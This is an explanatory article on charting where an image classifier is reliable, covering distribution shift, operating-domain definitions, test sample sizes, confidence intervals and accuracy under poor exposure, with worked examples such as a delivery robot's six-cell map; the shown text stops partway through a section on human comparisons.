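# Charting where an image classifier is reliable: poor light, subgroups and shifts away from the training data

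## What a performance map is and what a single accuracy figure hides

An image classifier is a computer program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of categories, such as species of moth or types of road sign. Developers usually sum up its quality by its accuracy, the share of test images it labels correctly. Because accuracy is an average, it can hide the fact that a classifier is nearly always right in daylight but wrong two times in five after dark. A performance map is a chart that gives the measured error rate, with its uncertainty, for each combination of conditions. Anyone who can run the classifier on labelled images can make one without looking inside the program.

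### Training and testing a classifier

Nearly all current image classifiers are neural networks. The network receives a photograph as a grid of numbers for brightness and colour. Many layers of arithmetic, using millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights, turn that grid into one score per category. The category with the highest score is normally the answer.

Training sets the weights. The developer collects images with known labels and runs them through the network in small batches. For each batch, the training program computes a loss, a number that grows as the scores move further from the correct labels, and then adjusts the weights slightly to lower it. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, explains that this procedure largely minimises the average loss over the training images. A kind of picture that makes up one training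 image in a thousand therefore has little effect on the final weights.

A large network can nearly memorise its training images, so a high score on them proves little. Developers therefore usually split their labelled data into a training set, a validation set for monitoring progress during training, and a test set that they use only after training ends (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2020, *Causality matters in medical imaging*). The test set is usually assumed to follow the same distribution as the training data (Modas, 2022, *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers*).

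This assumption limits what the test can establish. If every picture was taken by day, a random split puts only daytime pictures into all three sets, and even a high test accuracy doesn't measure how the classifier performs at night. Dive into Deep Learning describes a company that trained a roadside detector for self-driving cars partly on images from a game engine. The detector did very well on test images from the same engine but failed badly in a real car, because the engine had drawn every roadside with the same simple texture and the detector had learned to recognize that texture.

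Average accuracy can hide large differences even within a single collection of images. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, scored thirteen models on 31,250 photographs from ImageNet, a long-standing benchmark, after annotators had relabelled them. The best model, EVA-02, reached 90% overall. It scored 96% on photographs where the annotators' single label matched the original one, but 27% where the two differed. Relabelling alone also raised the overall accuracy of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, from 76% to 82%.

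### Distribution shift

The distribution of a set of images is how often each kind of image occurs with each label. Distribution shift is a difference between the distribution a model was trained on and the one it receives in use. If that difference can take any form, no one can guarantee anything about the model's accuracy. In the textbook's extreme case, the images stay the same but every "cat" label becomes "dog". Researchers therefore sort shifts by what changes and what stays fixed.

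One kind of shift, called covariate shift, changes the images but not their correct labels. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. Brightness and contrast differ, but the correct label for a pedestrian is still "pedestrian". A blurred lens or more fog than the designers expected has the same effect.

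In another kind of shift, the proportions of subgroups change. A subgroup is a part of the population of images whose error rate can differ from the average. Subgroups are often defined by the people in the pictures, but they can also be the life stages of an insect. Skinner and Hutchinson, in *Image recognition in iRecord*, report on the species classifier in a British wildlife-recording app. In a case study of mayflies, caddisflies and stoneflies, its first suggestion was right for 80% of images of adults and 40% of images of juveniles. If nine in ten pictures show adults, overall accuracy is 76%. The juveniles live in water, so a class of schoolchildren sampling a river might photograph mostly juveniles. If nine in ten of their pictures show juveniles, accuracy is 44%.

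*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a set of benchmarks for distribution shift, generalizes this by treating all the data as a mixture of domains, such as regions, hospitals or cameras, whose proportions differ between training and use. In one example, a model from that period identified land use in satellite images with 55.3% accuracy in the Americas and 32.8% in Africa. A domain can also be missing from the training data entirely, as when a hospital buys a system trained on other hospitals' scans.

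The proportions of the classes can also change. A plant-identification app receives many photos of snowdrops in February and hardly any in July. In *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023) measured how such changes affect accuracy in 30 medical image tasks. They tested each network on a class-balanced set, then on further images from the same source in increasingly skewed proportions, until the most common class outnumbered the rarest by ten to one. Accuracy on the skewed images differed from the balanced figure by up to 18 percentage points, and by up to 41 points after they recalibrated the networks' scores. Recalibration improved the decisions but made the balanced test a worse guide to accuracy in use.

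Real changes of setting tend to bring several shifts at once. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Choi and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 100,000 models under single and combined shifts. Combinations usually reduced performance more than one shift alone, but where one shift was particularly hard, adding easier ones made little further difference. Separate scores for "night" and "side camera" are therefore not enough to predict how well a classifier will do with a side camera at night, which is why it helps to chart combinations.

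### The map and its arithmetic

Each combination of conditions is a cell of the map, for example "twilight, camera at the side, older person". The cells must not overlap, and together they should fill the operating domain, meaning the stated conditions under which the maker intends the system to work. For a cell c, write a(c) for the classifier's accuracy there, so that its error rate is 1 − a(c). Write w(c) for the share of images in actual use that fall in c. The shares add up to 1, and the full list of them is the operational profile, a term from software engineering for how people will in fact use a program. Overall accuracy is then

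A = Σ w(c) a(c),

where the sum runs over all the cells.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) use the same identity for errors in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*: the chance of misclassifying the next input is the sum of every cell's error rate times its share of use. Their cells are much finer than those of a performance map. For a toy problem with only two input numbers, they drew a grid of 250 by 250 so that each cell would have a single right answer. Photographs have too many pixels for such a grid, so a practical map has to use conditions that people can name. Zhao and colleagues point out that ordinary accuracy testing assumes a test set that represents the operational profile. Developers often collect balanced data instead, because they do not yet know the profile or because they expect it to change.

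Suppose a classifier is right on 98% of images by day and 60% by night.

| Share of images taken at night | Day's contribution | Night's contribution | Overall accuracy | Share of all errors that fall at night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.95 × 98% = 93.1% | 0.05 × 60% = 3.0% | 96.1% | 51% |
| 40% | 0.60 × 98% = 58.8% | 0.40 × 60% = 24.0% | 82.8% | 93% |

Overall accuracy falls by more than 13 points, though accuracy within each cell has not changed. An outdoor camera could see much of this drop between June and December, and an operator who watched only the overall figure might look for a fault in the software. The overall figure is also not enough to work out the accuracy in each cell. An overall 96.1% could come from this classifier at 5% night use, or from one that is right 96.1% of the time both by day and by night.

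Skinner and Hutchinson in effect publish a map with one axis, the taxonomic group. They ran the classifier on more than 6.2 million images of almost 18,000 species in 75 groups, and its first suggestion was correct for 83% of the images. Accuracy was 92% for moths and 87% for butterflies, but only 14% for mosses and 10% for liverworts, and they warn readers not to apply the overall number to every group. They also calculate each group's accuracy both with every image weighted equally and with every species weighted equally. Weighting by species lowers the moth figure from 92% to 80%, because rarely photographed species then count as much as common ones. The image-weighted figure is more useful to someone with an ordinary garden moth, and the species-weighted figure to a specialist in rarities. Both may be somewhat too high, since the recording scheme also supplies verified images for training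 and some of the test images may have been among them.

The formula lets a tester measure a(c) once and recompute the total for a new profile, much as pollsters reweight a sample to match the electorate. *Mandoline* (Chen, Goel and colleagues, 2021) presents a method based on this idea. The user writes rules that sort images into slices, and the method compares how common each slice is in the labelled test data and in unlabelled images from the new setting. It then reweights the test results to match the new setting. When the slices captured the whole shift, the method's error in estimating accuracy was up to three times smaller than that of standard reweighting.

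The method's weak point is its assumption that a(c) stays the same when the profile changes, which may be false. For example, the 60% accuracy at night could be an average of 80% on lit streets and 40% on unlit roads, in equal numbers. If all the night images now come from unlit roads, accuracy in the night cell drops to 40%, and overall accuracy at 40% night use is 74.8%, not the 82.8% predicted from the map. Street lighting is a hidden property in Chen and colleagues' terms, because it matters to the task and shifts but is missing from the user's slices, and it biases the estimate. A cell can hide a bad subgroup just as the overall average can. Finer cells help, but each needs its own test images.

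### Training coverage and test coverage

Each cell of the map depends on both the training images and the test images. Training coverage is how well the training images represent the conditions of use, and it affects where the classifier works. Test coverage is how well the test images represent those conditions, and it determines where anyone knows whether the classifier works. A network may do well at dusk because its training set included many dusk images, but nobody can confirm this if the test set has none. A tester can also photograph a condition missing from the training set and establish that the classifier fails there.

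*Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) gives one way to measure both. The combinatorial coverage of a data set is the fraction of all valid combinations of conditions that appear in it at least once. A companion measure is the fraction of combinations in the test data that are missing from the training data, so 0 means none are missing and 1 means all are. For example, three levels of light (day, twilight, night) and two camera positions (front, side) make six combinations. Suppose the training set contains both positions by day but only the front camera at twilight and at night, while the test set contains both positions by day and at twilight. Each set covers four of the six combinations. One of the four tested combinations, the side camera at twilight, is missing from training, so the companion measure is 0.25. The front camera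 at night appears in training but not in the test set, and the side camera at night appears in neither. Both measures record only whether a combination is present, so one image of it counts as much as ten thousand.

A classifier still needs testing where its training data has good coverage. Hodge and colleagues describe the operating domain as a region that the trained model only approximates, and they illustrate the gaps with a traffic-sign reader for European roads. A rare sign with few training images falls in a part of the domain that the data covers poorly. The model may also fail to learn another sign because the developers chose the training settings that gave the best overall score, which leaves a gap inside the region it otherwise handles. Developers could spot the first gap by counting training images, but they would find the second only by testing the model on that sign.

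Testers can also decide how much to test each condition without regard to how common it is. When iNaturalist, a platform where people share wildlife photographs, released a new version of its classifier in 2024, it tested 1,000 randomly chosen observations from each group, none of them used in training. *New computer vision model v2.12 with 1,983 new taxa* reports an average accuracy of 89.1%, but the results ran from the 60s for Africa to the 90s for Europe and North America. Luck in the choice of training photographs probably doesn't explain a gap that wide. *Some thoughts on ML accuracy* describes how iNaturalist retrained a model on different photographs of the same species and concluded that such resampling probably changes accuracy by less than 2%.

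A cell without test images has no a(c), so the formula yields only a range. Zhao and colleagues fill their empty cells by letting the network vote on the right label, which requires them to assume that the network does better than random guessing there. Without such an assumption, the missing accuracy could be anything from 0 to 100%. If nobody had tested the day-and-night classifier after dark, its overall accuracy at 5% night use would lie between 93.1% and 98.1%, a range many users could accept. At 40% night use, it would lie between 58.8% and 98.8%.

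A performance map can replace knowledge of the computation that produces a network's answers only if someone with just the map can predict errors in use, and decide when to rely on the classifier, as well as someone who understands that computation. The person with the map must also be able to recognise when an image falls outside every measured cell.

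## Choosing the conditions to chart and the number of test images

A performance map covers only the conditions someone has listed, so the first step is to write down the operating domain. Engineers describe it as a tree of conditions, assign probabilities to the conditions, or work out its boundary from recorded data.

### Stating the operating domain

Work on driverless cars has produced detailed trees of conditions. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2023) published one as ISO 34503, mainly for vehicles that drive themselves under limited conditions. It has three main branches. Scenery covers things that don't move, such as lanes, junctions and tunnels. Environmental conditions include weather, airborne particles and illumination. Dynamic elements are the other road users and the vehicle itself.

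An earlier British specification has the same three branches and shows how to set limits for them. Khastgir (2020), in *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)*, defines daytime as above 2,000 lux and night as below 1 lux, where lux is the unit for light falling on a surface. Light rain is less than 2.5 mm an hour. One worked example, for a trial in a London park, allows rain up to 10 mm an hour and wind up to 15 metres a second, by day or night.

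People can read, debate and reuse a tree, and it can include conditions that nobody has photographed yet. Software can also check it. Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025), in *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language*, turned the ISO tree into a configuration file that rejects, for example, a lane width outside the permitted range. Their version is restrictive, meaning a condition belongs to the domain only if the engineer has listed it. Under a permissive definition, everything belongs unless the engineer has excluded it, so volcanic ash would be in a camera's domain if the designers never considered it. A restrictive list is safer for a map because an unforeseen condition counts as untested.

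ISO also distinguishes the conditions a system is designed for from the conditions in which people will use it, which it calls the target operational domain. For example, a classifier designed for daylight may be used in a town with long winter nights. ISO recommends also testing outside the design limits, so a map should include some cells beyond them.

*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) extends the plain tree with the frequency of each condition, using obstacle detection for driverless trains as its main example. The engineer enters how common each kind of weather, track or road user is, plus simple rules for how one condition affects another, such as fewer pedestrians in the rain. An algorithm then calculates the probability of every combination. These probabilities are the weights w(c) in the formula for overall accuracy, and a tester can also use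 them to draw test cases in realistic proportions.

Someone still has to find the frequencies. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, prefer real recordings, then reference simulations, then an assumption based on physics, then expert judgement. They compare the test data with the target using the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

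D = Σ P ln(P/Q),

where P is the target share of each level of a condition and Q is its share in the test data. Suppose real use is 60% day, 15% twilight and 25% night, but the test set is 85%, 10% and 5%. D is then 0.25. On their rule-of-thumb scale, anything below 0.05 is excellent, and values from 0.15 to 0.30 call for more images of the missing conditions. The comparison covers one condition at a time, so a test set could match on light and on camera position without containing a single side-camera image taken at night.

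Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, infer the boundary from recordings instead. They treat each recorded combination of conditions as a point and centre a smooth bump on it, which fades with distance. The heights of all the bumps at a new combination x give a score,

α(x) = 1 − Π(1 − αᵢ(x)),

so two bumps with heights 0.6 and 0.5 give 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. A combination belongs to the domain if its score reaches a threshold. They set the threshold on held-back recordings so that only a chosen share, such as 10%, should fall outside by mistake.

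A simpler boundary is the convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that encloses every point, but it also encloses any holes in the data. In a test on aircraft data with one region removed, the hull wrongly accepted 55% of points from that region. The bump method accepted 4%, which fell to 0.55% after the researchers gave it examples of what to exclude.

Recordings can reveal dependencies that no engineer thought to write down. But many recordings of a condition show only that the system often operated in it, not that it worked there. A boundary learned from recordings can also be too tight. At the 10% setting, it included only 59% of the validation points inside the domain of one aircraft system and 46% for another, because the recorded flights did not cover large parts of either domain. For most image classifiers, it makes sense to take the axes from a tree and the weights from a probabilistic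 description, then use recordings to look for combinations that both missed.

### Which conditions deserve an axis

A full tree has far more conditions than a map can hold. A condition should become an axis only if it plausibly affects errors, has a unit, and can be measured while the classifier is in use.

A small pilot test can check whether a condition affects errors. If the classifier gets 5 of 100 images wrong in dry weather and 20 of 100 in heavy rain, rain should be an axis of the chart. Wiesbrock's rule is to keep splitting an axis until the failure rate is likely to be the same throughout each class. By this rule, a night cell that mixes lit streets with unlit roads needs splitting if their error rates differ. Conditions can also be merged. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) suggests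 combining the type and intensity of precipitation into one condition, after checking that the merger doesn't hide anything dangerous.

Being able to measure a condition in use matters because an operator can act on a cell only if they know which cell the current image falls in. A light sensor measures illuminance, and the time and location determine the sun's height. Age is harder to measure from a picture, but an operator who knows what share of passers-by are older can still weight the cells correctly.

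Some conditions can't be measured with a cheap sensor. Ünal, Dierend and colleagues (2026), in *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain*, tested whether vision-language models, which take images and text as input, could recognise 232 features of road scenes, including markings, signs and weather. They used ten photographs per feature, mostly taken in daytime, so the results provide little evidence of how well the models recognise the same features at night. A model that sorts images into cells will also put some in the wrong cell, which makes the map less accurate.

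Defining conditions in units prevents two people from using the same word for different conditions. "Dark", for example, could mean a moonless field or a badly lit car park. Even lux bands can be too broad. The British band between night and day runs from 1 to 2,000 lux, which covers both a dim street lamp and a gloomy afternoon. Open Simulation Interface's *OSI KPIs definitions* has much narrower bands, including one from 0.001 to 0.01 lux for a night without artificial light. The tester should also record how the measurement was made. Khastgir requires a rainfall figure to include the period and area it covers, because rain can vary greatly within seconds and over tens of metres. A condition without a natural unit can often be given one. Camera position, for example, can be recorded as the angle in degrees from straight ahead.

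### Photographed, synthetic and rendered images

Photographs from the real camera are the best evidence for a cell, because they contain the actual sensor noise, glare and motion blur. But they are slow to collect. Fog may occur on only a few mornings a year, and someone has to label every picture.

Synthetic images, which are photographs altered with software or images made by a generative model, are cheaper to obtain than real photographs. A tester can darken one daytime photograph in ten steps and see where the classifier's answer changes, while everything else in the scene stays the same. But a darkened daytime photograph lacks the headlights, deep shadows and sensor noise of a real night scene, and people may dress and behave differently at night. A generative model can also change the object itself, making the label wrong.

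Rendered images come from a three-dimensional model of a scene, as in a computer game. The tester can set the sun's height, the fog and the camera angle exactly, and the program supplies the correct label. The tester can therefore fill cells for conditions that are rare or dangerous to photograph. But the classifier may respond to something peculiar to the renderer, as the roadside detector trained on game-engine images did.

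Rendered and synthetic images are most useful for finding weak cells, and photographs for deciding whether a cell is good enough. Wiesbrock recommends combining statistical testing with simulation because labelled images take so long to obtain. The tester should first fill a few cells with both kinds of image and compare the results. If the error rate at dusk is 8% on rendered images and 11% on photographs, the error rates from rendered images in neighbouring cells are probably too low as well, but the gap may not be 3 points everywhere.

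### How many images one cell needs

Suppose a tester wants to show that the error rate in one cell is below 1%. If the true rate were exactly 1%, the chance of classifying n independent images without an error would be 0.99ⁿ. For 95% confidence this chance must be no more than 5%:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1.

The tester needs 299 images without an error. A handy approximation is that n images without an error put the rate below about 3/n.

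Even good classifiers often fail this test. One with a true error rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of classifying all 299 images correctly. The tester can allow for errors by planning a larger test from the start. At most one error in 473 images, or at most two in 628, supports the same conclusion. Wiesbrock gives a formula for the number of images that also limits the risk of rejecting a good classifier. If the true error rate is 0.5%, the limit is 1%, and the tester accepts a 5% risk of passing a bad classifier and a 5% risk of rejecting a good one, the formula gives about 3,100 images.

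The limit should depend on what an error would cause. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) derives the performance required of a model from a safety objective, using the example of a camera system that detects no-entry signs while an aircraft taxis. The safety assessment allows the sign detector a failure probability of at most 2 in 10,000 per flight. Showing directly that the detector meets this limit would take about 15,000 independent encounters with a sign without a failure.

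However, the detector processes 12 images of each sign and confirms the sign after a set number of detections, so it can miss the sign in some images and still confirm it. If it needed 6 detections and misses were independent, a 10% miss rate per image would give about a 1 in 20,000 chance of missing the sign. But misses on consecutive images are unlikely to be independent, because the same fog or dirt on the lens can spoil all 12.

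This kind of testing cannot practically show that a classifier meets very strict error limits. In one of Wiesbrock's examples, a train may fail to detect a person on the track at most once in 100 million cases, and this limit applies to each group of skin colours separately. Showing that the limit is met would require about 300 million independent images for each group, with no errors.

### From one cell to a whole map

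Six conditions at four levels each make 4⁶ = 4,096 cells. At 299 images per cell, the map needs 1,224,704 images, and few testers can collect that many.

Some cells can be removed because the combination is impossible or harmless. A camera tester could remove heavy snow at 25 °C, for example. In their study of completeness, Stefani and colleagues began with 192,000 combinations of height difference, climb rate and time to closest approach for an aircraft collision-avoidance system. They removed those in which the aircraft were flying apart vertically or could not come dangerously close in the time left, and 76,416 remained. Their 1.97 million rows of existing data covered only 2,001 of these, or 2.6%, even though one row was enough for a combination to count as covered. A large dataset that was not collected for the purpose can therefore leave most combinations uncovered.

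Charting conditions two at a time saves much more. Six conditions form 15 pairs, and each pair has 4 × 4 = 16 cells, so there are 240 cells. Every image has a value for all six conditions, so it counts once in each of the 15 charts. If the tester balances the conditions so that every pair of levels appears equally often, 16 × 299 = 4,784 images are enough to put 299 in every cell.

A drawback of charting conditions in pairs is that each cell averages over the 256 combinations of the other four conditions. If all the combinations were equally common and the classifier failed on every image in one of them, the cell's error rate would rise by only 0.4 percentage points. Pairs are a good way to start, but the tester should add a three-way chart wherever there is reason to expect trouble, such as with a side camera at night in the rain.

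### Intervals and repeated images of one person

Most cells will contain some errors, and the map should then show an interval as well as a rate. The simplest textbook interval fails when errors are rare: with no errors, it has zero width, as if the tester had proved the classifier perfect. The Wilson interval avoids this. For an observed error rate p in n images, its two ends are

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n),

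with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. With 3 errors in 300 images, the observed rate is 1% and the interval runs from 0.3% to 2.9%.

The Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities. Its upper end is the error rate at which there would be a 2.5% chance of seeing this few errors or fewer, and its lower end is the rate at which there would be a 2.5% chance of seeing this many or more. For the same data, it runs from 0.2% to 2.9%. It contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is, but is often wider than necessary. The Wilson interval is usually narrower and contains the true rate close to 95% of the time on average. Clopper-Pearson is the better choice when a wrong claim of safety could do serious harm, and Wilson is fine for most maps.

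Both formulas assume independent images. Ten photographs of one man in a hood are not ten independent tests, because if the classifier fails on one it will probably fail on others. The design effect measures how much information this costs:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r,

where m is the number of images per person and r is the correlation between the results for two images of the same person. At r = 0 every image counts in full, and at r = 1 each person counts once. Suppose a test has 2,940 images of 300 people, so m = 9.8, and assume r = 0.3. The design effect is 1 + 8.8 × 0.3 = 3.64, and the 2,940 images are worth about 808 independent ones. To match 299 independent images, the tester needs about 1,090.

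Taking more photographs of the same 300 people would not help much, because any number of them would give at most as much information as 300/0.3 = 1,000 independent images. It is better to find new people. The same correction applies to frames from one video or images from one site. The tester has to take r from earlier data or assume a cautious value, since r cannot be estimated from a test without errors. The correction is larger if a few people supply most of the images.

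### Sharing information between cells

Even a good plan leaves some cells with few images. Regression can fill them in by assuming that conditions act in a regular way. A common form, logistic regression, models the logarithm of the odds of an error as a sum:

ln(e / (1 − e)) = baseline + effect of light + effect of camera position + …,

where e is the error rate in a cell. For six conditions at four levels, the model has 19 numbers to estimate instead of 4,096. It assumes that poor light multiplies the odds of an error by the same factor whatever the camera position. The tester can relax this by adding a term for every pair of levels, which brings the total to 154 numbers, but the model still can't represent trouble that arises only when three conditions coincide.

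Bayesian pooling moves each cell's estimated error rate towards the average of similar cells, most strongly where data are scarce. Suppose the average error rate is 4% and, judging by how much well-measured cells differ, we give that average the weight of 50 images, as if every cell began with 2 errors in 50. A cell with no errors in 10 images then gets an estimate of 2/60 = 3.3%, which is more believable than zero. The estimate for a cell with 60 errors in 500 images only falls from 12% to 11.3%.

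Pooling assumes there is no reason to expect the sparse cell to differ from the others. This is often false for the cells that matter most, since a condition may be rare in the data because it is unusual. If the classifier fails on 3 of 10 images of wheelchair users, pooling lowers the estimated failure rate from 30% to 8.3%. A map should therefore show the raw count next to any pooled estimate, and the tester should collect more images before relying on a cell that looks acceptable only after pooling.

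### Choosing which images to label next

A tester often has many unlabelled images but can label only a few. A random sample gives a fair estimate of accuracy, but *Iterative Assessment and Improvement of DNN Operational Accuracy* (2023) notes that when the network is accurate, most of the labelling effort goes to images it classified correctly. *Operation is the hardest teacher* (2021) describes a method called DeepEST, which picks images the network is more likely to misclassify and then corrects the estimate for the uneven selection.

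Suppose a classifier is unsure about 500 of 10,000 images and confident about the rest. The tester labels 200 from each group and finds 40 errors among the unsure images and 2 among the confident ones. The raw error rate, 42 in 400, is far too high an estimate for the full set. Weighting each group by its true share gives 0.05 × 20% + 0.95 × 1% = 1.95%. A random sample of 400 would have estimated the rate about as precisely, but would have given the tester only about 8 errors to study. The correction works because the tester knows how likely each image was to be chosen. *DeepSample* (2024), a comparison of sampling methods, notes that some heuristic methods don't provide these probabilities and so can't guarantee an unbiased estimate.

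The same idea applies to a whole map. After a first round with equal numbers in every cell, the tester can send the next batch to cells whose intervals include the acceptable limit, because those are the only cells where more images could change the decision. If the aim is a more precise overall figure, the tester should start with cells that are both common and uncertain. The tester should fix the number of rounds in advance or use intervals designed for repeated checking, because someone who checks the result after every image and stops at the first good one will eventually approve many bad cells.

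### False alarms from many comparisons

A map with many cells will contain some that look bad by chance. If a classifier has the same error rate everywhere and a tester checks each of 240 cells for a difference at the 5% level, about 12 cells will appear to differ. The worst cell will also look worse than it is. With a true error rate of 3% everywhere and 299 independent images per cell, the worst of 240 cells would typically show about 6%. Chance can also hide a problem. If every cell had a true error rate of exactly 1%, about 12 of the 240 would still pass the 299-image test.

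The simplest protection is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted chance of a mistake by the number of cells. For 240 cells, 5% becomes about 0.02%, and the number of error-free images needed per cell rises from 299 to 844. The correction is worth the extra images when a single wrong approval could hurt someone. For a first search, it is usually better to limit the share of flagged cells that are false alarms, as the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure does, or to retest the flagged cells on new images. A second test at the 5% level would leave fewer than one of the 12 false alarms on average.

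### A map of six cells

In a hypothetical example, a delivery robot's classifier decides whether a person is in front of it. Every test picture contains a person, so an error is a miss. The operator accepts a miss rate of up to 5% per picture because the robot takes several pictures before it moves. The map has three bands of light and two camera positions. Each person appears in 9.8 pictures on average, and r is again 0.3, so the tester divides the number of pictures by 3.64. Each Wilson interval has 99.2% confidence, after a Bonferroni correction for six cells.

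| Light | Camera | Pictures | Worth in independent pictures | Misses | Miss rate | Interval | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 2,000 lux | Front | 5,460 | 1,500 | 109 | 2.0% | 1.2–3.2% | Use |
| Over 2,000 lux | Side | 3,640 | 1,000 | 109 | 3.0% | 1.9–4.8% | Use, and recheck after any change |
| 1–2,000 lux | Front | 1,820 | 500 | 73 | 4.0% | 2.3–7.0% | Test more; drive slowly until then |
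| 1–2,000 lux | Side | 728 | 200 | 87 | 12.0% | 7.1–19% | Do not rely on the classifier |
| Under 1 lux | Front | 109 | 30 | 0 | 0% | 0–19% | Do not use yet; collect pictures of new people |
| Under 1 lux | Side | 0 | 0 | – | – | 0–100% | Do not use |

The front camera at night has the best score on the map, but some of the weakest evidence to support it. Its 109 pictures show only about 11 people, so the true miss rate could still be 15%.

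The front camera is probably within the limit in low light, but proving it would be expensive. If the true rate is 4%, the tester would need roughly 9,700 pictures in all to narrow the interval to one percentage point on either side. Adding a lamp to the robot or retraining the classifier may be cheaper.

A regression model with separate effects for light and camera position, fitted to the first three rows, predicts a miss rate of 6% for the side camera in low light, which is half the measured rate. The operator therefore has good reason not to use the same model to fill in the empty cell for night.

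## Measuring accuracy as the light gets worse

The delivery robot's map divides light into three bands, but the classifier receives a photograph taken after the camera has adjusted its settings for the darkness. A test of accuracy in poor light therefore has to record both how dark the scene was and which settings the camera used.

### What poor light does to a photograph

A camera sensor counts photons, the particles of light. They arrive at random, so the count from a pixel that collects N photons on average will typically be off by about √N. In a bright scene, a pixel might collect 10,000 photons, give or take 100, an error of 1%. With a hundredth of the light, it collects 100, give or take 10, an error of 10%. Engineers call this error shot noise, and better electronics can't remove it.

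The electronics add noise of their own. Park, Ha and colleagues (2025), in *DarkQA*, a low-light test for the vision of household robots, model three further kinds: read noise from the circuit that measures each pixel, row noise that leaves faint bands across the picture, and the rounding of each measurement. Read noise doesn't shrink with the light. If its typical size is σ, in the same units as N, the ratio of signal to noise is

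N / √(N + σ²).

With σ = 5, the ratio is about 100 for 10,000 photons, 8.9 for 100 photons and 1.7 for 10.

*Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (Baek, Park and colleagues, 2024) describes the side effects of the three ways a camera can get a brighter picture. A longer exposure collects more light but blurs anything that moves. A wider aperture, the opening in the lens, leaves less of the scene in focus. A higher ISO setting amplifies the sensor's signal and its noise. Automatic exposure sets a combination of the three that should look right to people. The camera then reduces noise and corrects the colours, but processing can't recover detail the sensor never recorded, and noise reduction can smooth away fine texture.

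Long exposures can severely blur moving people. *SynDORBench* (Yee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulates a common type of fixed camera that captures 187.5 pixels per metre at a distance of 5.4 metres. At that distance, someone crossing the view at 1.4 metres per second moves about 4 pixels during a 1/60-second exposure and about 260 pixels, nearly three times the width of their body, during a one-second exposure.

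### Exposure value and stops

Photographers measure exposure in stops. One stop more means twice as much light, and one stop less means half. The exposure value, or EV, combines the three camera settings in one number:

EV = log₂(F² / t) − log₂(ISO / 100),

where F is the f-number, which is larger for a smaller aperture, and t is the exposure time in seconds. Bright scenes need a high EV and dark scenes a low one.

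*SNAP* (Kotseruba and Tsotsos, 2025) used EV 11 as the correct exposure for a table lit at 1000 lux and EV 5 for the same table at 10 lux, because these were closest to the camera's automatic choice. An f-number of 5.6 with 1/60 second and ISO 100 gives EV 11. To reach EV 5, a photographer could raise the ISO to 6400 or leave the shutter open for one second. Both photographs would be about equally bright, but the higher ISO would add noise, while the longer exposure would blur anything that moved.

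The exposure offset is the number of stops by which a photograph is overexposed or underexposed. At an offset of −1 the sensor received half as much light as it should have, at −3 an eighth as much, and at +2 four times as much.

### Accuracy at each exposure

Kotseruba and Tsotsos photographed ten types of object, including cups, ties, laptops and phones. Each of their 100 scenes had two to five objects of one type on a grey cloth in a blacked-out room. They lit the scenes at 1000 lux, roughly an overcast day, and at 10 lux, roughly twilight. They took the pictures from a tripod, using 18 exposure times, seven ISO settings and five apertures. After discarding pictures that were more than 95% pure black or pure white, they had 37,558 photographs. Nothing in the scenes moved, so the long exposures caused no motion blur.

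They tested 23 classifiers, 16 detectors (which also draw a box around each object) and 13 vision-language models. Only two of the classifiers had about the same average accuracy on these photographs as on ImageNet. Both were versions of CLIP, a type of network trained to match pictures with captions. The other classifiers' accuracy fell by 10% to 50%, although the scenes were simple and the objects all belonged to ImageNet categories.

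Exposure explains only part of the loss in accuracy. For example, many classifiers mistook modern phones for iPods because most ImageNet pictures are more than a decade old. The average also gives a lot of weight to exposures that a working camera would rarely produce, so its operational profile doesn't match any user's.

Accuracy peaked within two stops of the correct exposure, and in that range eight of the ten best classifiers matched or beat their ImageNet scores. Outside it, every classifier did worse, and under-exposure did more harm than over-exposure. Large models trained on a lot of data lost the least accuracy. Every classifier that averaged above 80% had at least 200 million weights and was trained on at least 400 million images. One of the largest, a CLIP version of the ConvNeXt network, still classified more than 70% of pictures correctly at −5 stops, where they look almost black,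 and at +8, where they look almost white. Smaller models may do badly on poorly exposed pictures because most training photographs are well exposed.

Detectors lost accuracy faster than classifiers, even within two stops of the correct exposure, and they did worse on over-exposed pictures than on under-exposed ones. Their errors were mostly failures to find or name an object, and their boxes stayed fairly accurate. A team that adds a detector therefore can't assume that its classifier's exposure results apply to the detector.

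Kotseruba and Tsotsos pooled the two light levels, so a correctly exposed picture taken at 10 lux counts the same as one taken at 1000 lux. Their results therefore show the effect of wrong exposure rather than of a dark scene, which limits their use for charting accuracy against light. The two often occur together on a moving robot, because it can't keep the shutter open for a second, but a camera on a tripod can take a bright picture of a still object in a dim room.

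### How people compare

To compare the vision-language models with people, Kotseruba and Tsotsos had 43 volunteers answer the same questions. Each volunteer looked at 200 photographs and either named the type of object or counted the objects. Each photograph appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a mask that cut off further processing of the image.

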